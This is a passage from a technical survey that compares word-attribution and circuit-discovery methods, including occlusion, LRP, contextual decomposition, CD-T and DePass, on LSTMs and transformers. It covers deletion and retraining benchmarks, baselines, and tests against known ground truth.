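| LRP-half | −3 | 3 |

The standard deviations are as high as 16 points in the first column, so the top four methods are practically tied there. The ranking differs from that on subtraction, where gradient times input passed and occlusion and CD failed. LRP-all is the only method that does well on both tasks.

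The numbers in the second column are low because the true class's score doesn't reflect a word's effect on other classes. Suppose the true class has a score of 1 and a wrong class has a score of 2, and one word adds 2 to the wrong class's score without affecting the true class's. Deleting this word corrects the prediction. The true class's score stays at 1, so the class-score version of occlusion gives the word 0. But the true class's probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73, so the probability version gives the word −0.46 and deletes it early. CD and LRP also explain the class score, so 50 is a fairer standard for them than 100. LRP-all reaches 50, but CD does not.

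### Why occlusion's 100 is partly circular

Arras and colleagues put occlusion at 100 because it calculates its scores in much the same way as the test does, by removing words and measuring the change. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) shows that this similarity can guarantee a perfect score. One common measure ranks the words by their scores, ranks them again by the effect of deleting each one alone, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. Occlusion gets a 1 on this measure for any model and any text, because its scores are those effects. It is also the best possible method for finding the single word whose deletion is most likely to change the answer.

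The advantage shrinks when several words go, because occlusion has only measured what happens when one is missing. Zhou and Shah tested this with a version of RoBERTa that sorts Stanford reviews into positive and negative. The second column below gives the average fall in the output as the words disappear one after another, until none is left:

| Method | Answers changed by deleting the top word (%) | Average fall over all deletions |
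|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 26.4 | 0.509 |
| LIME | 25.5 | 0.682 |
| SHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 23.0 | 0.612 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9 | 0.525 |
| Random order | 3.4 | 0.218 |

Occlusion ranks first in one column and fourth in the other. A likely reason is that reviews often use several words to make the same point, and occlusion gives low scores to words that duplicate each other. Zhou and Shah also searched directly for the deletion order that scores best on such measures, and the order they found reached 0.740.

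So another order of deletion could exceed the 100 when two or three words are deleted. LIME and SHAP might have done so, but Arras and colleagues left out methods that rely on sampling. CD's 92 is better evidence for CD than the 100 is for occlusion, because CD never deletes a word and still finds words whose deletion changes the answer. However, the test uses only the order of the words' scores, not their sizes.

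### Agreement with a model that ignores word order

Murdoch and colleagues compared CD's word scores with the weights of a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights, whatever the order of the words. They calculated the correlation on the Stanford reviews and on Yelp reviews of at most 40 words:

| Method | Stanford | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 |
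| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |

Cell decomposition is an earlier method by Murdoch and Arthur Szlam. It tracks how much each word changes the LSTM's memory and how much of the memory remains at the end. It beats contextual decomposition on Yelp.

Arras and colleagues object that a bag of words ignores context, which an LSTM can use. One can reply that the two models can't differ very much overall. The bag-of-words model labels 83.2% of the Stanford reviews correctly and the LSTM 87.2%, so with two classes they must give the same answer for at least 70% of the reviews. A word that raises the bag-of-words output will probably also raise the LSTM's output in most sentences, and a method whose scores didn't reflect this would be suspect.

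The reply justifies using the correlation as a rough check, but not to rank the methods. If the LSTM uses context, a faithful method should have a correlation below 1, but nobody knows how far below, so we can conclude little from the difference between 0.758 and 0.724. The comparison also favors CD, because CD is designed to exclude the joint effects of a word and its context, and bag-of-words weights contain no such effects. Leave-one-out includes them, so it would correlate less even if it measured its own quantity perfectly.

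### Phrases that disagree with the review

One film review in the Stanford data praises an actress in its first half and then continues "but it gets harder and harder to understand her choices". Murdoch and colleagues collected reviews like this one, in which a phrase that makes up between one and two thirds of the text has the opposite sentiment to the whole review. The data include human labels for phrases as well as for reviews. Murdoch and colleagues argue that a good method should give the positive phrases clearly higher scores than the negative ones.

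The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures how well a method's scores separate positive phrases from negative ones. It is 0 if the scores don't separate them in the right direction and 1 if they separate them completely. CD reached 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58, integrated gradients 0.33 and cell decomposition 0. CD's 0.74 means that at some cut-off, the share of positive phrases scoring above it is 74 percentage points higher than the share of negative phrases. Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score.

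This is good evidence that CD can isolate the sentiment of a phrase. It is weaker evidence that the other methods are wrong, because a human label for a phrase describes the phrase on its own. Suppose the network largely discounts what comes before "but". Removing the praise then hardly changes the output, and since leave-one-out measures that change, a score near zero is correct. Arras and colleagues similarly object that such labels ignore the rest of the sentence.

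To study negation, Murdoch and colleagues looked for short phrases that begin with a word like "not" or "lacks". Some negations turn a negative phrase positive, as in "isn't a bad film", and others do the reverse, as in "isn't very interesting". For each phrase, they calculated the interaction between the negation and the words it negates. With CD, the interactions for the two kinds of negation were clearly separate and were among the largest of all the interactions in short phrases. With leave-one-out, the two kinds overlapped around zero. Murdoch and colleagues concluded that their LSTM had learned a mechanism for negation. One could check this without an attribution method by comparing the network's outputs for "a bad film" and "isn't a bad film".

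### Mixed-up reviews and verbs

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) designed tests that need neither deletion nor human labels for words. They shuffled the sentences of many documents, joined them in groups of ten and had a network classify each mixture. If the network classifies a mixture as positive, the word with the highest score should come from a positive review. They did this with Yelp reviews and newsgroup posts on 20 topics.

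In a second test, networks read the beginning of a sentence from Wikipedia and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Here the highest-scoring word should be the verb's subject. The table shows how often the methods succeeded on LSTMs, including a small set of newsgroup posts in which a person had marked the relevant words. The version of LRP gives no relevance to gates, like LRP-all:

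| Where the top word should be | Random word | Occluding one word | Occluding seven words | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: review of the predicted class | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Newsgroups: post on the predicted topic | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Newsgroups: words marked by a person | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia: subject of the verb | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Picking a random word scores well on Yelp because a mixture that the network classifies as positive consists mostly of sentences from positive reviews. Occluding one word scores barely better than chance there, and on a convolutional network it scores worse than chance, with 0.61 against 0.66.

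Occlusion does better on reviews and topics but worse on verbs when it covers seven neighbouring words at a time and gives each word the average effect of the windows that contain it. Poerner and colleagues point out that occlusion can miss evidence when the text has more relevant words than the window covers. The subject of a verb is usually one word, so a wide window mixes its effect with that of its neighbours. The choice of output may also have affected the results. Occlusion explained the class score here, and on Yelp the gradient methods mostly did better when they explained the probability.

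Occlusion was about as good as any method tested at picking out the subject of the verb, scoring between 0.85 and 0.91 on the four networks. Deleting the word instead of zeroing it scored only 0.79 to 0.81, perhaps because deletion disrupts the grammar more. So occlusion can succeed on a task where word order matters. But the test checks only which word ranks first, not the signs and sizes of the scores, which the subtraction task does check.

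The expected answers are also imperfect. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a reasonable clue to a plural verb. Human markings may miss words that a network uses. The surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the newsgroup posts, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network has probably learned to use it, but the annotator didn't mark it. The researchers tested cell decomposition but not CD.

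### A deletion test also needs a baseline

A deletion test has to put something in place of the removed input, just as occlusion does. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that this choice can determine which method wins, even for a linear model. Take f(x) = x₁ + 3x₂ at the point (6, 1):

| How the test removes an input | Change from x₁ | Change from x₂ |
|---|---|---|
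| Sets it to zero | 6 | 3 |
| Adds random noise with an average of 0.5 | 0.5 on average | 1.5 on average |

With zeros, x₁ matters more, and occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients provably rank the inputs in the best possible order. With noise, the change depends only on the weights, and methods that use the plain gradient do best. Each test favours the methods that treat a missing input the same way it does.

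The researchers found the same instability in a large image classifier. The ranking of over 15 attribution methods changed depending on whether they replaced pixels with black, blur-like, noisy or other values. Replacements that removed more information also made the images more unusual for the network. The reverse test, which starts from an empty image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, gave a more stable ranking. But about 80% of a method's grade in that test came from images unlike the training data, so the stability may mainly reflect how the network treats such images.

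Their remedy is an image built so that the network's second-to-last layer outputs only zeros. They reject software that fills in a missing region from its surroundings. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the software replaces the snow with more snow, and the classifier's evidence stays in the picture. Resampling a word with a language model has the same weakness.

Arras and colleagues report similar results when they set words to zero instead of deleting them, so their ranking doesn't depend on that choice. They also compare every method with random deletion. *BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022) recommends also comparing the tested model with one trained on shuffled labels, which can't have learned anything useful. If deletions make the tested model perform worse than that one, lost information is probably not the only cause, and the unusual inputs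 may also contribute.

### Retraining after the deletion

Another way to deal with odd inputs is to train a new network on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the highest-scoring inputs from every training and test example, trains a fresh network on what remains, and measures its accuracy. Accuracy fell much less with retraining than without it, which suggests that much of the usual drop comes from the oddness of the altered images. Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, but retraining takes so much computation that ROAR has been limited to small experiments.

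But the scores explain the original network, not the new one, which may learn to use a second copy of a deleted clue. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, describe another problem. Suppose "dull" has a high score in negative reviews and a negative score in the few positive reviews that contain it. Removing the highest-scoring words deletes "dull" from the negative reviews but leaves it in the positive ones. The new network can then learn that "dull" indicates a positive review. Its accuracy stays high, and the method gets a bad grade because it scored "dull" correctly.

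In their experiments on images, this test ranked three gradient methods below random removal, as it had in earlier work. They propose keeping the highest-scoring inputs instead of removing them, and retraining only the last layer of the original network, which takes less compute and stays closer to the network under study. With these changes, integrated gradients came first on three small datasets, as they expected from theory. This argument is slightly awkward because they judge the test partly by whether it ranks the methods as expected, and then use it to judge methods. When integrated gradients later did no better than chance on an image transformer, they blamed the method rather than the test.

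The shape of the deleted region can also matter more than the scores. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of each picture in a set of bird photographs and retrained. The new network was right 62% of the time when the removed pixels were chosen individually at random, but only 5% of the time when they formed one random rectangle. Neither choice uses any information about a network, but ROAR would rate the rectangle as a far better explanation.

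Blurring a heatmap also makes the removed regions more compact. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the grade in 76 of 81 comparisons. Song and colleagues note that text may behave differently, since their evidence comes from images.

### How a method can pass here and fail at subtraction

Single words convey much of a review's sentiment. The bag-of-words model, which only adds up weights, is right about five times out of six. To the extent that an LSTM also adds up weights, reviews resemble the addition task, where occlusion and CD were almost perfect. Deleting "superb" removes its contribution without changing the meaning of "boring". In the subtraction task, by contrast, how the network treats a number depends on whether another came before it.

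Word order matters in some reviews, but the network may make little use of it. Arras and colleagues tested their network on pairs of words. When a negation came before a positive word, the network classified 60% of the pairs as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive. When a negation came before a negative word, it still classified 99% of the pairs as negative or very negative. A heatmap that showed "never" turning "awful" into praise would look sensible but misrepresent how this network behaves. The network also misclassified "it never fails to engage us", and the researchers suspect that "fails" outweighed "never".

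Reviews are especially easy when one word decides the label. Zhou and Shah created such reviews by assigning labels at random, so that the original text was useless for predicting them, and then adding a word like "terrible" or "excellent" that matched the new label. Occlusion gave the added word the highest score every time.

The researchers then spread the clue over many small words, for example by changing every "a", "an" and "the" to "a" in one class and to "the" in the other. About 27% of the words carried the label. They selected as many of the highest-scoring words as there were clues and measured what share of them were clues. The share was 40% for occlusion, 27% for random scores and 65% for SHAP. When so many words repeat the same clue, removing one changes the prediction little. Occlusion's low score may also be partly due to the network, which could solve the task using only the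 punctuation.

A deletion test would not have revealed occlusion's failure on subtraction. In the imagined network that treats a blank step as a relevant number of 0, blanking the filler 0.7 changes the output more than blanking the 0.9 does. A test that blanks each method's highest-scoring step and measures the change would therefore rank occlusion, which chooses the filler, above gradient times input, which chooses the 0.9.

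## Contextual decomposition and known answers in transformers

The arithmetic task and Hao's tests used LSTMs, whereas most current language models are transformers. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) worked out rules for splitting a transformer's internal values into β and γ. They use the method, called CD-T, to find which internal parts of a model carry out a task, but the same rules can also score words.

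### Splitting attention

For linear layers, CD-T uses the rule of Singh and colleagues, which splits the bias between the two parts in proportion to their absolute values. If the chosen words contribute 3 to a unit, the other words contribute −1 and the bias is 0.8, then β gets three quarters of the bias and becomes 3.6, while γ gets the rest and becomes −0.8.

Attention needs a new rule. At each position, an attention head computes a query q, and for every token it can look at, a key k and a value v. The query and the keys determine a set of weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

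```
a_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d)
y   = Σ_i a_i v_i
```

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. CD-T splits each query, key and value into β and γ. It multiplies the β of the query by the β of each key, applies softmax to these products alone, and uses the resulting weights to average the β's of the values. This average is the β of the head's output, and the rest of the true output is γ. Murdoch and colleagues averaged over orders inside each σ and tanh, but CD-T computes only the output that the relevant part would produce by itself.

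In a small example, the first layer has two tokens, with single numbers for vectors and no biases. The head computes its output at the second token, whose query is 2. The two tokens' keys are 1 and −1, and their values are 1 and 0. The query-key products are 2 and −2, so the first token gets a weight of 0.982 and the output is 0.982.

When the phrase is the first token alone, the query's β is zero because the query comes entirely from the second token. The β parts of both query-key products are therefore zero too, so softmax gives each token a weight of 0.5, and the first token's score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The remaining 0.482 goes to γ because it exists only through the match between the second token's query and the first token's key. When the phrase is the second token alone, its score is zero because its value is 0. The output's β includes the 0.482 only when the phrase contains both tokens.

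So far this resembles CD's treatment of gates in an LSTM. But if we swap the two keys, the head almost ignores the first token, and its score stays the same:

| Keys | True weight on the first token | Occlusion with zeros | CD-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.5 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.5 |

In the second case γ is −0.482, so the sum is still correct. With 20 tokens, the equal weights would be 0.05, and the first token would score 0.05 in both cases. So the score for a single word read from another position in the first layer doesn't depend on where the head attends. In later layers the word has already influenced other positions, so the queries at those positions have a relevant part and the problem is less extreme.

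Hsu and colleagues describe their equations as free of approximations. That is true of the sum of β and γ, but the split between the two depends on the chosen rules.

### Finding the heads that carry out a task

A circuit is a set of internal components, such as attention heads, that together produce a certain behaviour. Researchers usually find circuits by patching, which applies occlusion to components inside the model. They run the model on one input, replace a component's activation with its value from another input, and measure how much the output changes.

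CD-T starts from an attention head instead of a word. It sets β to the difference between the head's output and an average activation, and γ to that average. The algorithm propagates both parts forward to the model's output, picks the heads with the highest relevance, and then looks for earlier heads that are relevant to those. It also prunes heads that don't help, and stops when the circuit performs about as well as the whole model or no longer improves.

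This again requires choosing a baseline, which word-level CD had avoided. Hsu and colleagues call the choice of average subtle and compare it to choosing a replacement in patching. For artificial sentences, one can average over versions with other names or years. Ordinary text has no obvious set of such versions, so Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, averaged over an equal number of real examples from each class.

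Nur'aini and colleagues also changed the relevance score. Between internal components, CD-T divides the size of β by the size of γ and ignores the sign, so it can select heads that work against the right answer. Hsu and colleagues consider this an advantage because some circuits contain such heads. Nur'aini and colleagues wanted only heads that support the correct label, so they scored each head by how far it pushes in that direction. When they replaced the selected heads' activations with averages in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, its accuracy on Indonesian sentiment fell by 53%. Replacing the activations of the same number of random heads outside the circuit lowered it by 14%.

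Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on three tasks for which other researchers had found circuits by hand:

1. In indirect object identification, the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
2. In the greater-than task, it completes "lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41.
3. In the docstring task, it predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

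The first two tasks use GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, and the third uses a four-layer attention-only model. CD-T recovered the heads in the circuits found by hand with an average AUROC of 97%, where 50% is chance. The researchers compared it with two methods based on patching, ACDC and EAP. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that make little difference. It often took hours and was no more accurate than CD-T, which takes seconds. EAP, which estimates the effects of patching from gradients, was about as fast as CD-T but slightly less accurate on the first two tasks.

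They also replaced the activations of every head outside a circuit and measured how much of the model's performance remained. On all three tasks, CD-T needed fewer heads than EAP to match the full model. The circuits found by hand performed better than those of the same size from either method.

### How good a reference is a hand-found circuit?

Hsu and colleagues call circuits found by hand an "imperfect reference standard". Researchers found these circuits largely by patching, so a method that predicts the effects of patching will tend to agree with them. For indirect object identification, CD-T also takes its average activations from the same altered sentences as the manual analysis. Testing CD-T against these circuits is therefore partly circular, but less so than grading occlusion by deleting words, because CD-T calculates its scores without running the model on a patched activation.

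The docstring task shows how the reference can be wrong. The CD-T circuit has nine heads, five of which belong to the eight-head reference circuit. The other four count as errors. But three of those four improve the reference circuit, as its discoverers had noticed. Adding them raises the share of examples it answers correctly from 54% to 66%.

A circuit can also reproduce the behaviour without resembling the hand-found one. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, ran their own version of CD-T on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and let it choose MLP blocks as well as heads. MLP blocks are the layers between the attention layers that process each position separately. The table compares it with EAP and a version of EAP based on integrated gradients:

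| Method | Hand-found heads recovered (%) | Faithfulness, others patched | Faithfulness, others set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-T | 0 | 0.894 | 1.000 |
| EAP | 60 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 60 | 1.000 | 0.698 |

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone behaves like the full model. The first column considers only each method's 15 highest-ranked components. CD-T's 15 included all 12 of the model's MLP blocks, which left room for at most three of the 15 hand-found heads. The faithfulness scores describe a larger circuit than these 15 components. So the zero doesn't refute the 97%, which came from ranking heads alone, but it shows how much the result depends on which components are ranked.

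Seth and colleagues also used the rankings to decide which 30% of a three-billion-parameter Llama model to remove. With CD-T's ranking, the model kept 50% of its original accuracy on yes-or-no questions, slightly less than with random removal. With the best circuit method, it kept 99%. CD-T's equations are only approximate for some parts of this architecture, and the study used one random seed.

A benchmark without hand-found circuits can still have the same circularity. The competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) grades circuits by their faithfulness averaged over different sizes, which again depends on what happens when the other components are disabled.

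### Transformers trained around a known circuit

One can get a firmer standard by choosing the circuit first and then building a transformer that uses it. Tracr, a compiler, does this by translating short programs directly into weights. The resulting models are exact but unlike trained ones, since most of their weights are zero. Hao's hand-built LSTMs have the same drawback.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) combine the two approaches in *INTERPBENCH*. They assign each step of a known program to a component of a new transformer. They then train the transformer to give the same answer as the program when a step's result and the matching component's activation are both replaced with their values from another input. With this training alone, unassigned components could contribute to the answer, so they also replace those components' activations and penalise any change in the output.

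The benchmark has 86 such models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. Their weights are distributed much like those of normally trained models. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare five methods. ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the components. In an earlier comparison on a few tasks, including some with circuits found by hand, neither had clearly done better. EAP did poorly, but its version with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. The researchers suspect that training the models to perfect accuracy made their gradients very small, so EAP may have failed for the same reason gradient methods failed on Hao's saturated networks.

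They didn't test CD-T. It outperformed ACDC and EAP on circuits found by hand, but that is a poor basis for predicting how it would do here, because ACDC and EAP compare quite differently with each other on this test.

Even this ground truth is incomplete. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages, only the components in the circuit mattered, but when they used zeros, some others did too. The training stops an unassigned component from varying with the input in ways that affect the answer, but the component can still contribute a constant that the model needs. The benchmark also specifies only which components belong to the circuit, so a method could pass while giving the inputs scores of the wrong size or sign, the kind of error found in the subtraction task.

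### Known words in real sentences

The 2025 verb-agreement benchmark of Arras and colleagues returns to scores for words. It contains about 29,000 real sentences. The full results, in per cent, show how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject:

| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | – | 69 | 78 | 78 | 29 | 8 |
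| BERT large | – | 56 | 64 | 56 | 21 | 8 |
| GPT2-small | 87 | 74 | 71 | 59 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT2-XL | 89 | 82 | 78 | 58 | 32 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69 | 69 | 88 | 28 | 37 | 24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61 | 75 | 89 | 28 | 38 | 24 |

ALTI-Logit is the method here most similar to CD. It splits the output forward through the attention layers but doesn't trace the contributions of MLP blocks back to individual words. It performs best on GPT-2 but does worse than AttnLRP on Llama, and the researchers can't explain why. A good result on one family of models is therefore weak evidence that a method will work well on another.

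The comparison includes neither occlusion nor CD. Arras and colleagues do explain why they left out integrated gradients and a similar method, which both average gradients over altered inputs. These methods require an extra pass through the model for every altered input, as well as choices, such as the baseline, that a user cannot tune without a ground truth. Occlusion shares both drawbacks. But a benchmark with expected answers is a good place to find out which baseline works, and the 2019 test included occlusion with zeros.

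The expected answers come from a program that parses the grammar and sometimes makes mistakes. Wrong answers can change a method's score considerably. An earlier benchmark wrongly used the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even if it belonged to another verb. On GPT2-small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on that benchmark for how high it ranked the subject, and 0.81 on the corrected data.

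Grammar also doesn't determine what the other words should score. A method did well on one of the four measures if it gave the subject a positive score and every other token a score of zero or less. Most methods did worse than random scores on this measure, and the researchers concluded that its assumption was wrong.

Editing a sentence gives another kind of known answer. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features out of a large set. Theirs has 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 small. They made 100 minimal pairs of sentences by deleting the only sentiment word from a review or adding a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence. A method succeeds if it ranks the features that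 the edit changed above randomly chosen ones:

| Edit | AUROC of SHAP | AUROC of fixed classifier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment word removed | 0.520 | 0.503 |
| Sentiment clause inserted | 0.792 | 0.610 |

Chance is 0.5, so SHAP found the changed features after an insertion but not after a removal. Both edits affected the language model itself, moving its preference between "wonderful" and "awful" in the expected direction for 77% of removals and 70% of insertions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a removal changes many features slightly, so no single one stands out. If the scores were computed on the edited sentence, that may also contribute, because the deleted word's features are no longer active there and the method can only credit their absence.

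The test has a weaker ground truth than subtraction, because a feature can change without affecting the output. SHAP also explained a small classifier trained on the features, not GPT-2's own answer. In a related experiment without minimal pairs, three attribution methods agreed moderately to strongly with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), but their rankings correlated at most 0.28 with the measured effects of changing the features. Methods that produce similar heatmaps may therefore share a mistake.

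### A decomposition with fixed attention weights

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the most troublesome step of CD-T, which is splitting the attention weights. It takes the weights from the normal run of the model and uses them to mix the parts of the values. It also tracks one part per token in a single pass, instead of one phrase against everything else, so there is no γ for joint effects and the tokens' scores add up to the output.

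In the two-token example, the first token now gets 0.982 when the head attends to it and 0.018 when it doesn't. The second token gets nothing, although its query directed the attention. LRP-all makes the same assumption, which has the same weakness here as in the moneybag task, where the input that opens a gate gets no credit.

An MLP block needs another rule because its neurons apply a nonlinear function to a sum. DePass keeps each neuron's actual output and divides it among the tokens with a softmax over their contributions to the neuron's input. Every token's share therefore has the same sign as the neuron's output, even if the token pushed that output in the opposite direction.

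Hong and colleagues tested DePass mainly by masking tokens. On factual questions and indirect object identification, masking the tokens with the highest DePass scores reduced the probability of the right answer more than masking those chosen by gradient or attention methods. They also put false statements before a question and masked the tokens that DePass identified as misleading. The false statements lowered Llama-2-7b's accuracy from 58% to 10%. Masking raised it to 43%, compared with 26% for an earlier method. On a second dataset, the earlier method did better for two of the six models. None of these tests has known correct scores to check DePass against, and none compares it with CD-T.

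### Subtraction in a transformer

There appears to be no published test of CD on a transformer that adds or subtracts numbers. The greater-than task involves numbers, but its reference answer is a circuit that researchers found by hand. We can still work out what CD's rules would do in two idealised designs.

In the first, a single neuron receives 0.9 from one token and −0.6 from another and passes on their sum, 0.3. CD's linear rule splits this correctly. But Hsu and colleagues add a step to keep long calculations stable: where β and γ have opposite signs, they set one to zero and give the other the sum. DePass divides the 0.3 with its softmax:

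| Method | Score of 0.9 | Score of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| CD-T, after the stabilising step | 0.3 or 0 | 0.3 or 0 |
| DePass | 0.245 | 0.055 |

Both methods lose the minus sign. DePass also assigns a share of the output to filler tokens that contribute 0 to the neuron, because e⁰ is 1. Twelve such fillers would together receive 80% of the output.

In the second design, an attention head does the subtraction. It gives each of the two numbers a weight of 0.5, and their values are 1.8 and −1.2, so the output is again 0.3. DePass gives the expected scores of 0.9 and −0.6. If CD-T is applied to a sequence of 14 tokens as in the two-token example, it replaces both weights with 1/14 and gives 0.13 and −0.09. These scores would pass the two correlation tests of the arithmetic task, but they are seven times too small. CD-T would also give a score to any filler with a nonzero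 value, even if the head gives it no weight.
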